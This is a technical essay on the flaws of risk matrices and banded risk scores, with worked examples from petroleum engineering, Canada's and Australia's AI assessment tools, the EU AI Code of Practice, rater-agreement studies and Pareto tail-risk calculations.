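### Logarithmic axes

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that logarithmic axes ease some of the limitations of linear matrices. For example, they can remove the ban on red cells in the bottom row, because the proof of that ban needs likelihoods close to zero and a logarithmic axis never reaches zero.

Take the earlier tenfold scales, with yearly probabilities that start at 1 in 100,000 and losses that start at $1,000, and let each level run up to ten times its starting value. The expected loss of a hazard with likelihood level L and severity level S is then between

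$10^(L + S − 4) and $10^(L + S − 2)

A rare catastrophe (L = 1, S = 5) has an expected loss of $100 to $10,000. It can be red if no green cell goes above $100, so green has to stop at L + S = 4. Cells that add up to 5 are yellow. Consistent colouring then makes every cell that adds up to 6 or more red, which is 15 of the 25 cells. A designer who finds that too many has to either give the rare catastrophe a milder colour or treat it more strictly than other hazards with the same expected loss.

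The lowest category also needs a floor. If the form defines "rare" as "less than 1 in 100,000", the bottom row runs down to zero again and the ban returns. The cells also stay wide. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's example bands, a single cell holds hazards averaging from one death in 100,000 years to one in 1,000 years (counting injuries as fractions of a death).

### How many pairs a matrix can put in order

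Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The remaining pairs aren't necessarily ranked wrongly. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid in the one permitted 3×3 colouring, 12% of pairs have one red hazard and one green, and weak consistency guarantees that their order is right. Another 43% have two hazards of the same colour, so the matrix doesn't rank them. In the rest, only one hazard is yellow, and the order given by the colours is usually right but can be wrong. Adding cells doesn't steadily increase the guaranteed share, which is 22% for the permitted 4×4 colouring and 16% for the 5×5 colouring in the table.

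To show that a matrix can be worse than useless when the severe hazards are the rare ones, Cox used a 2×2 matrix and hazards that all lie on the line

frequency = z − severity

If z is 0.75 and the cut-off on each axis is 0.5, hazards with severities between 0.25 and 0.5 are low on both axes. The matrix rates them as low, although their actual risks run from 0.125 to 0.141. All the other hazards are high on one axis and low on the other, so the matrix rates them as medium, but their actual risks run only from 0 to 0.125. The matrix therefore puts every pair of one medium and one low hazard in the wrong order. If severities are spread evenly along the line, following the labels and tossing a coin for ties would put 28% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time. The matrix satisfies weak consistency, but that doesn't help here because none of the hazards is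 red.

Real hazards rarely lie on a straight line, and Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the effect in actual data. They combined Canadian frequency estimates for 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood with their own severity scores on a tenfold scale. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the infections the matrix rated medium still had higher calculated risks than those it rated low. However, the low band covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3.

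Vatanpour and colleagues got a reversal only after adding four artificial hazards based on the trend in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, came out as medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 came out as low. They conclude that Cox's problem is genuine but was limited in practice. Their test was not demanding, since none of the infections rated high or very high. They also quote Levine, who judges matrices for such hazards less harshly than Cox does, calling them "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

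### Thirty papers from the petroleum industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a paper presented in 2013, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how oil and gas engineers build their matrices. According to JPT's summary for petroleum engineers, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, they searched an industry library and found 527 papers. They kept those from 2000 onwards that both recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one, then dropped repeats of the same example, which left 30.

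All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a hazard could be yellow even though its expected loss was higher than that of a red one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a 5% chance of losing $250 million, which is yellow and has an expected loss of $12.5 million, and a 45% chance of losing $25 million, which is red and has an expected loss of $11.25 million. The $250 million and $25 million losses are both in the top severity category, which starts at $20 million and has no upper limit. A loss of $50 billion, on the scale of BP's after the Macondo blowout, would go in the same category.

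The words on the axes had no common meaning either. In one paper, "frequent" meant more than once a year, and in another it meant more than once in ten years. Engineers also seemed to avoid the ends of the likelihood scale. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83% of the likelihood ratings were in the middle categories, compared with 52% of the severity ratings. An even spread over a five-level scale would put 60% in the middle three.

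#### The lie factor

Thomas and colleagues measured distortion with a "lie factor", which they adapted from Edward Tufte's work on misleading graphs. It compares the relative increase in a real quantity with the relative increase in its score:

lie factor = [(V₂ − V₁)/V₁] ÷ [(s₂ − s₁)/s₁]

The lie factor is the percentage change between the midpoints of two categories divided by the percentage change between their scores. In one drilling matrix, going from level 3 to level 4 raises the midpoint loss from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%. The score rises by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. Nine of the 30 papers gave enough figures to calculate an average lie factor. (The text has "None of the 30", evidently a misprint for "Nine".) The averages for severity ranged from 1 to 745, and one paper had an average of 5,935 for probability.

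Any logarithmic scale has a large lie factor, so these figures alone don't show that a scale is faulty. The paper with a lie factor of 5,935 for probability has one of 96 for severity, and the category widths that Thomas and colleagues list explain both numbers. The upper limits of its first four severity levels are 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the measured range, so the 96 comes from an ordinary tenfold scale. An engineer could use this scale without much harm by adding its levels instead of multiplying them. On the probability scale, the limits are about 0.001%, 0.1%, 1% and 100%. One step up can therefore mean ten times more or a hundred times more, and neither adding nor multiplying the levels corrects for this.

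#### Scoring from the top or from the bottom

Most of the papers gave the worst category the highest score, but five gave it the lowest and treated the smallest product of scores as the most urgent. Thomas and colleagues show that this choice matters, using three things that can go wrong when a well loses drilling fluid and a matrix with six levels on each axis.

| Outcome | Probability | Typical loss | Expected loss | Product, 6 is worst | Product, 1 is worst |
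|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout comes last with one direction of scoring and first with the other. A little algebra shows why. Reversing the scores replaces L and S with 7 − L and 7 − S, and

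(7 − L)(7 − S) = 49 − 7(L + S) + LS

L + S is 8 for both the well-control problem and the blowout, so only LS differs. A larger LS makes a hazard more urgent when high scores are bad and less urgent when low scores are bad. If the engineers added the scores, the order would be the same whether high or low scores were bad.

Small shifts in the cut-offs along an axis can also change how the outcomes rank. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability category at 1% or less and made each later limit n times the one before. The last three columns show the products for the same three outcomes, where higher scores are worse.

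| n | Limit between levels 3 and 4 | Limit between levels 4 and 5 | Fluid losses | Well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 4.6% | 9.9% | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 4.8% | 10.6% | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 5.1% | 11.4% | 24 | 20 | 18 |

The well-control problem ranks first in the first row, last in the second and in the middle in the third, although its probability is 10% in all three. This is an unfavourable case because the hazards are close to the limits, and the study does not show that any driller made a worse decision because of a matrix. But someone assessing a hazard with a 10% probability cannot tell from the finished matrix that its designer could as easily have set the limit at 9.9% as at 10.6%.

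### One mitigation point in Canada's tool

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets cut-offs for both the impact levels and the mitigation deduction, and the two can act together. For example, a project might have 98 raw points out of 169.

| Mitigation score | Share of 77 | Deduction | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | None | 98 | 58.0% | III |
| 62 | 80.5% | 14.7 | 83.3 | 49.3% | II |

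One more mitigation point lowers the score by almost nine percentage points and moves the project down one level. Under the 2023 directive, the department would no longer have needed the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision. The point could come from any of the 41 mitigation questions, whether or not the safeguard was related to what made the project risky. The same can happen to any project with 87 to 99 raw points.

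The printed bands also have gaps. Level II ends at 50% and Level III begins at 51%, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance has no rule for fractions in between. With no deduction, a raw score of 85 is 50.3% and a raw score of 86 is 50.9%. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent would put the first project in Level II and the second in Level III. Dropping the fraction would put both in Level II, and treating everything above 50% as Level III would put both in Level III. The payroll department published its assistant's score of 45.9 as 46, which suggests rounding to whole points but doesn't show how the tool treats percentages. The project with 98 points is too far from the gap for rounding to affect its level.

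Some jump is unavoidable because a human either makes the final decision or doesn't, but the jump at 80% mitigation is a choice. If the deduction grew with every mitigation point and reached 15% at 77 points, each point would take only about 0.2 off this project's score, and a single point could change the level only of a project already next to a boundary. The all-or-nothing rule does give departments a strong reason to reach 80%, but it gives them no reason to go further, and a department that has no hope of reaching 80% gets no reason to add mitigation at all.

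### What could justify a cut-off

The cost of acting can give a cut-off a definite meaning. If a safeguard costs C a year and prevents a fraction e of an expected loss E, it pays for itself when

eE > C, or E > C/e

so C/e is the natural cut-off for that safeguard. Suppose the insurer could have a second clerk check its letters and files, which costs $20,000 a year and halves the expected loss, or could buy a yearly security audit, which costs $6,000 and prevents a quarter of it. The cut-offs are $40,000 and $24,000. With an expected loss of $32,000, the insurer should buy the audit and not the second clerk. A band that imposes both duties at the same score must get at least one of them wrong for some systems. Canada's levels each bring several duties at once, and a score in points does not convert into an expected loss in the first place.

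Cut-offs can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on hazard studies in the chemical industry, describes company matrices that rated severe but unlikely accidents so harshly that they required safeguards "which may not be warranted". An organisation may have good reasons to spend more on preventing such accidents than their expected loss suggests, and measures of tail risk can reflect those reasons, but the organisation should be able to state them.

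Legislators can also set a cut-off by law, usually on something that is easy to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). This threshold measures computation rather than harm, and it goes out of date. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the European Commission's Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it. Krisper gives the example of EU energy labels. As appliances improved, the A to G scale needed an A+, then an A++ and an A+++, and regulators eventually had to start again from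 A, which a label in watts would have avoided.

An organisation can instead start from the harm it is prepared to tolerate. Krisper recommends stating how large a loss is acceptable at probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Krisper concedes that these thresholds are also arbitrary, but they are in units that other people understand. A board member can object that a 10% chance of losing $5 million is too much, but is unlikely to have a strong opinion about 51% of 169 points.

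When events are frequent, outcomes can show whether people are applying the cut-offs well. To measure this, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) scores a forecaster's warnings by adding up a separate score for each column of the matrix except the leftmost. Its framework is meant for any field where the matrix models the risk adequately. A company that deploys a new AI system a few times a year would not build a useful record nearly as quickly as someone who issues warnings every week, especially for its worst outcomes.

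### Tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models. The European Commission's chapter lets them use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in words or numbers. Its examples include a one-word score such as "critical", a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a matrix that gives probability in percentage ranges and damage in ranges of euros. Only the last of these would let an outsider check the matrix's colours against expected loss.

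Companies define risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must base the tiers on the model's capabilities and may also use its tendencies, risk estimates and other suitable measures, so the decision does not have to depend on the estimate. For some risks, they can use other criteria if tiers don't fit. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. This prevents a problem with the drilling matrix, whose top category included every loss above $20 million, however large. A developer whose model reaches the highest tier has to define another above it and forecast when its models will reach it.

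The tiers still need cut-offs, and companies choose their own. They must explain in writing how the tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and which safeguards each tier would require. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for changes in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

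Suppose a tier begins where a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. Later testers with better prompts have found that first assessments of earlier models were up to 12 points too low, and the company expects updates after release to add 5 more. The company should then treat the tier as reached at 43%. This margin leaves a jump at the cut-off but moves it to a score below which a model is probably safe even if the test was wrong.

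The Commission's chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and gives no figure, so a company in a hurry could choose a small one. It would have to give details of the margin to the EU's AI Office in its report on the model. A margin is also hard to apply to some of the formats that the chapter accepts. A company that rates risk in categories such as "moderate" cannot subtract 12 points from a rating, so it can only act a whole category early or not act early at all.

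A company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so it must act on a model that is still below the cut-off but getting closer.

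## How much small changes in scoring change the outcome

A safety margin works only if it is wider than the errors it has to absorb, so a company needs to know how much its scores can change while the system stays the same. A score can change because a different person does the rating, the designer picks different weights, or the formula combines the ratings differently. Each of these needs its own test, because fixing one may not fix another. Training raters to read a question the same way, for example, won't settle a dispute about weights.

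### Different raters

Some of the best evidence on how consistently raters score comes from CVSS, the security industry's 0-to-10 rating of software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) gave 196 professional users four flaws each to rate. As part of a CVSS rating, users choose whether an attacker reaches the flaw over a network or locally. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose "network" and 30% "local". For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose "local" and 40% "network". The majority was correct under the official guidance in both cases, so about 30% to 40% of these professionals got a basic question wrong.

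The effect of changing one answer depends on the question. For a flaw that does maximum damage and is easy to exploit once the victim opens a file, changing the attack vector from "network" to "local" lowers the CVSS 3.1 score from 8.8 to 7.8, which is still in the high band. Changing the answer from no to yes on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component raises the score from 8.8 to 9.6, which is critical. Wunder and colleagues found that users answered this question inconsistently too.

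The same person's ratings also change over time. When 59 of the participants rated the same four flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. If the changes were independent, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce that figure. Wunder and colleagues report that 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

Likelihood ratings also vary because people attach different numbers to the same words. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 2009 with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers' estimates departed from the panel's definitions even when they had the definitions in front of them. The team later found that printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.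 A risk form that says "unlikely" and puts the percentages in an appendix is open to the same misreading.

Studies of AI risk ratings suggest that raters agree much more when the question is narrow. The studies mostly use statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that controls robots and other physical systems, two experts made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a response had identified the source of a danger. Their agreement was between 0.97 and 1.00. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had language models judge medical answers. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four categories that the models could recognise from explicit wording, such as a stated dosage. It was only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, both of which require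 clinical judgment.

The largest recent panel of human experts shows a similar pattern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, and showed them each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. Among other things, the experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk, from 1 to 5. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this gap comes from the definition of consensus, which required more than 60% of the ratings to be at the median. Because 5 is the top score, a median of 5 already guarantees that at least half of them are. Still, many band cut-offs fall in the middle of the scale, where the experts reached consensus less often.

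On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. On average, they gave false information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, with a confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Saeri and colleagues count it among the 18 risks above 10%, but they treat 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes in the wording of the severity levels could move a risk across it. In a pilot, they set the threshold for "catastrophic" at a loss of $10 billion, but they realised that some AI risks might already cost more than that each year and raised it to $100 billion.

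### Sixteen questions in New South Wales

One remedy is to calculate the risk level from simpler answers instead of asking people to judge it. In February 2026, the Australian state of New South Wales announced a new AI Assessment Framework that does this, according to GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026). Agencies used to judge the risk level themselves, in an assessment that could take more than 40 hours. They now answer 16 questions about matters such as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences, and a spreadsheet calculates whether the risk is low, medium or high. The NSW Government says this takes 15 minutes.

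The spreadsheet applies several layers of logic, according to *Building Trust in Government AI* by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped with the design. Some layers are rules that pick out dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress, and another adds up a score. If the layers disagree, the framework treats the case as one that may need a closer look. A public chatbot that helps people apply for government services is rated high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive.

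Two officials who give the same 16 answers will now get the same label, which the old framework did not guarantee. But they may answer differently. If two officials had a 95% chance of agreeing on each question, independently of the others, they would agree on all 16 only 44% of the time. Many of those differences would be harmless, but not one that triggers a high-risk rule. Fixed questions therefore move the disagreement from the label to the answers, where a reviewer can at least see it.

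CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases. Twenty of these were reference cases with a known risk level, drawn from real government projects, the EU AI Act and incident databases, and the results matched expectations. This is good evidence that the spreadsheet works as its designers intended, but not that people fill it in consistently. CSIRO gives no figures on how often two users agree. An easy way to find out would be to give ten agencies the same project description and compare their forms.

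### Agreement and accuracy

Disagreement limits accuracy. If raters split 60/40 on a question with one right answer, at least 40% of them are wrong. The converse doesn't hold, because raters can all make the same mistake. Suppose each rating is the true value plus an error b that all the raters share and an independent personal error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n raters is then

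b² + σ²/n

Close agreement shows that σ is small, and adding raters shrinks the second term further. Neither reveals anything about b.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their answers averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in a 2023 survey averaged 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the errors in these answers were independent, the models' average would be accurate to about 0.3 points and the researchers' to about 0.6. But the averages are 6 points apart, so unless the right answer changed a lot between the surveys, at least one group's answers share an error much larger than these margins. Kauk thinks the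 models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and doesn't treat them as independent judgments.

Shared errors can make scores too high or too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o, which judged how chatbots handled suicidal users. GPT-4o's ratings agreed almost perfectly across five runs (0.98), but when it disagreed with clinicians, it most often assigned a high potential for harm to what they had called best practice. An organisation that replaces a human panel with one model may get very repeatable scores that are consistently too high or too low.

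*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that its model estimates were within 6% of the human experts' probabilities on average. It cautions that this close match could reflect genuine agreement, or only that its simulated experts were less diverse than real ones.

### Different weights

Sensitivity analysis is the general name for checking how a result responds to its inputs. For a banded score, it takes four steps.

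1. Calculate the score and band with the published weights.
2. Change one input at a time over a range that someone would seriously defend, and note where the band changes.
3. Draw all the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, recalculate the score, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the share of draws that land in each band, along with the ranges.

A formula for AI agents in banks shows what this can turn up. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score each agent as

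R = α(I × A) + (1 − α)T

I is the impact of an error, from 1 to 10, and A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is a score for the agent's software tools, up to a maximum of 20, in which a tool that can make irreversible changes counts ten times as much as one that only reads internal data. The weight α is 0.6. An agent is in Tier 1, the strictest, if it scores at least 75% of the maximum score, and in Tier 2 if it scores at least 40%. The bank must collect at least 500 samples of a Tier 1 agent's reasoning before the agent can run, compared with 200 for Tier 2.

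A hypothetical agent with I = 10, A = 4 and T = 11 scores 40α + 11(1 − α) out of a maximum of 50α + 20(1 − α). The maximum also depends on α, so the cut-offs have to change when α does.

| α | Score | Maximum | Share of maximum | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 35 | 72.9% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 28.4 | 38 | 74.7% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 31.3 | 41 | 76.3% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 34.2 | 44 | 77.7% | 1 |

The agent changes tier when α passes about 0.615. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't derive their α of 0.6 from data, so it would be hard to show that a bank that preferred 0.65 was wrong.

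With α back at 0.6, raising autonomy to 5 also puts the agent in Tier 1. So does adding one tool that reads internal data, which raises T to 11.5 and the score to 28.6, just over the cut-off of 28.5. The paper's abstract claims a proof that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier", but the proof shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, too few to reach Tier 2 by themselves. Tools can still push an agent over a cut-off if its score is already close.

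Changing one input at a time can miss interactions between inputs. If the impact rating is 9 instead of 10, the agent stays in Tier 2 whatever α is, so the choice of α matters only if the rating of 10 is correct. Drawing random values for all the inputs together accounts for this. Suppose α is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 0.7, the impact rating is 10 with 80% probability and otherwise 9, and autonomy is 4 with 80% probability and otherwise 3 or 5, equally often. The agent then falls in Tier 1 in about 37% of draws and in Tier 2 in 63%. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error in these figures would rarely exceed one percentage point.

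The 37% depends on the ranges sampled, so it should not be read as the probability that the agent belongs in Tier 1. If only α varies, the agent falls in Tier 1 in 42% of draws when the range is 0.5 to 0.7, 92% when it is 0.6 to 0.8, and none when it is 0.4 to 0.6. An analyst who wants a particular tier can get it by choosing the range, so the results should include the ranges used.

When a formula has several weights, the random weights have to add up to 1. Scaling ordinary random numbers to that total produces too many sets of nearly equal weights. Taking the negative logarithm of each number before scaling makes every possible set equally likely. The next table uses this method for the three invented skills from the discussion of the Skill Agentic Risk Score, which has five weights.

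| Skill | Published label | Benign | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a public database | Benign | 52% | 39% | 8% |
| Edits a team's documents, with undo | Suspicious | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Middling on everything | Suspicious | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Changing the weights makes no difference to a skill with the same rating on every criterion, but it can put the database skill, whose ratings are uneven, in any of the three bands. Many possible weight sets are unrealistic, and some put nearly all the weight on one criterion. If each weight varies by up to 25% either side of its published value, the database skill counts as suspicious in a little over a third of draws and the document editor in about three-quarters, so neither label is secure. A reviewer who saw these shares would do better to look at what the skills do than to argue about which weights are correct.

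### Different rules

The dashboard from *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built around the EU's Code of Practice, has a slider that lets users set w, the weight on capability, in the earlier formula s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is safety and c is capability. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 scores 90 when w is 0, 60 when w is 0.5 and 40 when w is 1. On the dashboard's scale from F− to A+, raising w from 0 to 1 lowers the model's grade from an A to about a C−, even though its test results are the same.

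Moving the slider can also reverse the order of two models. A less capable and less safe model, with s = 70 and c = 40, scores 20 points lower than the first at w = 0 and 20 points higher at w = 1. They swap places at about w = 0.38. No experiment could find the right value of w, because w determines what the score measures. At w = 0, the score measures how readily a model does harmful things, and at w = 1, it measures how little the model can do of any kind. Someone choosing a customer service model and someone worried about the theft of a model's weights could reasonably want different settings.

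A second control switches between average scoring and worst-case scoring, which keeps only the lowest result for each test item. The pipeline tests each model on five altered forms of every item, four variations on the request and one simulated workplace scenario. Worst-case scoring lowers all 18 models' scores, by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have nearly equal average scores, 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3, evidently because Llama's failures are spread over many more items.

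Worst-case scores are lower than average scores partly because a model must pass every form of an item to get credit for it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of an item's five forms would average 90%, but its worst-case score would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Adding more forms would lower that score further without the model becoming less safe. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of forms per item.

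### Rankings that hold

Designers often report that other weights give the same ranking, and there is a simple reason to believe many of them. Suppose system A beats system B by a total of D, and its lead on criterion i is dᵢ, which is negative where B is better. If someone moves a share m of the total weight between criteria, the lead can shrink by at most

m × (largest dᵢ − smallest dᵢ)

The order stays the same as long as D is larger than this. A ranking is therefore more stable when the overall gap is wide, or when the leader is ahead by a similar amount on every criterion. If A is ahead on all the criteria, no set of weights can put B in front.

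Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, compared two models that answer technical support queries, using eight weighted metrics. On long queries, gpt-oss-120b beat Llama 3.3 70B by 0.81 to 0.71, and it stayed ahead with equal weights and with extra weight on retrieval. It led on all eight metrics, so it would have stayed ahead under any weights. On short queries, gpt-oss-120b led by only 0.015, and Llama was better on two metrics, including whether the documents supported its claims. That metric has a weight of 0.20, and raising it above about 0.37, with the others scaled down to keep the total the same, would put Llama ahead. By the formula above, moving just 11% of the total weight from helpfulness to support would also put Llama ahead.

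Changing the scoring method affects the dashboard's scores more than its rankings. Switching from average to worst-case scoring reverses only 5 of the 153 possible pairs of models, and the models in each of those pairs had average scores within 2.4 points of each other. The top three stay in the same order. Both rankings come from the same tests, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. The 17 bank agents that Narayanan and Nagaraj list all stay in their published tiers for any α from 0.5 to 1. The invented agent changed tier so easily because its score was a tenth of a point from a cut-off.

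Large gaps in scores also remain when the raters change. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* used four language models to judge financial work by four models, two of which, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were also judges. Correlations between the judges' rankings of the 20 combinations of task and model ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, with the highest between two judges from the same company. Even so, all four judges put Llama 3.3 70B last. It averaged 3.15 out of 5, while the other three models averaged between 4.09 and 4.31. The judges disagreed about which of those three came first, and GPT-5.5 ranked itself first.

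A stable ranking of systems may not settle whether to deploy one, because a deployment rule compares a system's score with a fixed cut-off rather than with other systems' scores. Three of the four judges gave GPT-5.5 average scores between 4.19 and 4.44, above the paper's minimum of 4.0 for high-stakes work. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it 3.38.

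## Why a single cell cannot describe rare severe losses

A rating can come out the same whoever assigns it and still be a poor description of the risk. Every rater may agree that a leak of customer data is unlikely and its harm moderate, although the leak could be one misdirected letter or every file the company holds. The case against describing such a hazard with one cell of a risk matrix has three premises:

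1. A hazard can lead to losses of many sizes, each with its own probability.
2. A matrix entry records one likelihood and one severity.
3. Two hazards can have the same likelihood and almost the same typical loss, but very different probabilities of an enormous loss.

If all three are true, two hazards can belong in the same cell and have very different tail risks.

The first premise holds for most AI failures. For example, an agent that can delete files might delete one draft or the whole archive. The premise fails for a hazard with a fixed cost, such as missing a deadline when the contract charges $50,000 for it, so one cell describes that hazard well enough.

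The second premise is true of an ordinary matrix by design, but an assessor can work around it by entering the hazard several times, for example as a likely small leak and a rare large one. This is an improvement if somebody later reads the rows together. The third premise is a mathematical claim that one example is enough to prove.

### Two hazards with similar medians

The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses that are usually small and occasionally huge. With a minimum loss of 1, the probability that a loss X is greater than x is

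P(X > x) = x^(−a)

for any x of at least 1. The exponent a controls how quickly large losses become rare, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Suppose hazard A has an exponent of 1.5, hazard B has an exponent of 1.1, and one unit of loss is $10,000.

| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Average loss | 3 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Loss that 1% of cases exceed | 21.5 | 65.8 | 3.1 |
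| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | 65 | 724 | 11 |
| Probability of a loss above 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 16 |

A rater who pictures a typical incident will think of a loss of about $16,000 for A and $19,000 for B, and will give both the same severity score. But in the worst 1% of cases, the average loss from B is 11 times that from A.

The figures come from two formulas. A fraction t of losses exceed (1/t)^(1/a), which gives the median when t is a half and the third row when t is 1%. The average loss above a threshold v is v × a/(a − 1), as long as a is greater than 1. The multiplier a/(a − 1) is 3 for A and 11 for B, so the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is 65 for A (3 × 21.5) and 724 for B (11 × 65.8). Those cases account for 22% of A's expected loss and 66% of B's.

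Part of the gap between A and B comes from losses too large to happen, since real losses can't grow without limit. If no loss can exceed 1,000 units, or $10 million, the averages for the worst 1% fall to 58 for A and 223 for B. B's average is still nearly four times A's, so the third premise still holds with this cap.

### Measures of the tail

Value at risk is one standard way risk analysts describe the part of a distribution that the median leaves out. It is the loss that only a chosen share of cases exceed. At the 99% level, it is 21.5 for A and 65.8 for B, as shown in the third row of the table. Its weakness is that it does not reflect how bad the remaining 1% of cases are. If every loss in the worst 0.5% of cases doubled, the 99% value at risk would stay the same.

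Conditional value at risk, also known as expected shortfall, fills that gap by averaging the losses beyond the value at risk. It is 65 for A and 724 for B. However, it depends on the most extreme losses, for which an organisation has the least data.

Both measures reduce the tail to one number. An exceedance curve keeps all of it, by showing the probability of a loss at least as large as each possible size. If each hazard has a 20% chance of causing an incident in any year, and never causes more than one, some points on the two curves are:

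| Loss of at least | Yearly probability, hazard A | Yearly probability, hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 0.63% | 1.6% |
| $1 million | 0.02% | 0.13% |
| $10 million | 0.0006% | 0.01% |

The curves start at the same point but differ by a factor of 16 at the end. A board that would accept a loss of $10 million no more than once in 20,000 years could approve A and reject B. A matrix entry gives roughly one point on such a curve, with precision limited by the width of its categories. Many different curves can pass through that point, so the entry does not determine the probability of larger losses.

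### The worst credible case in Australia's matrix

The usual reply is that competent assessors don't rate the typical outcome. They rate the worst credible one, so the loss of every file counts however unusual it would be. Australia's federal government has an AI assessment tool that shows how well this works. The agency that maintains it, the Digital Transformation Agency, published a matrix in *Risk assessment for use of AI* that combines five likelihoods with five consequences. For each consequence, this table lists the likelihoods that lead to each rating:

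| Consequence | Rated low if | Rated medium if | Rated high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Never | Rare | Unlikely or anything more probable |
| Major | Never | Rare or unlikely | Possible or anything more probable |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely, possible or likely | Almost certain |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible or anything more probable | Never |
| Insignificant | Rare, unlikely or possible | Likely or almost certain | Never |

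The tool's 2024 pilot version had the same matrix, in *Threshold assessment*. The current version dates from December 1, 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) refers assessors to a matrix in a separate template, so an agency should check that template's cells before relying on the published ones.

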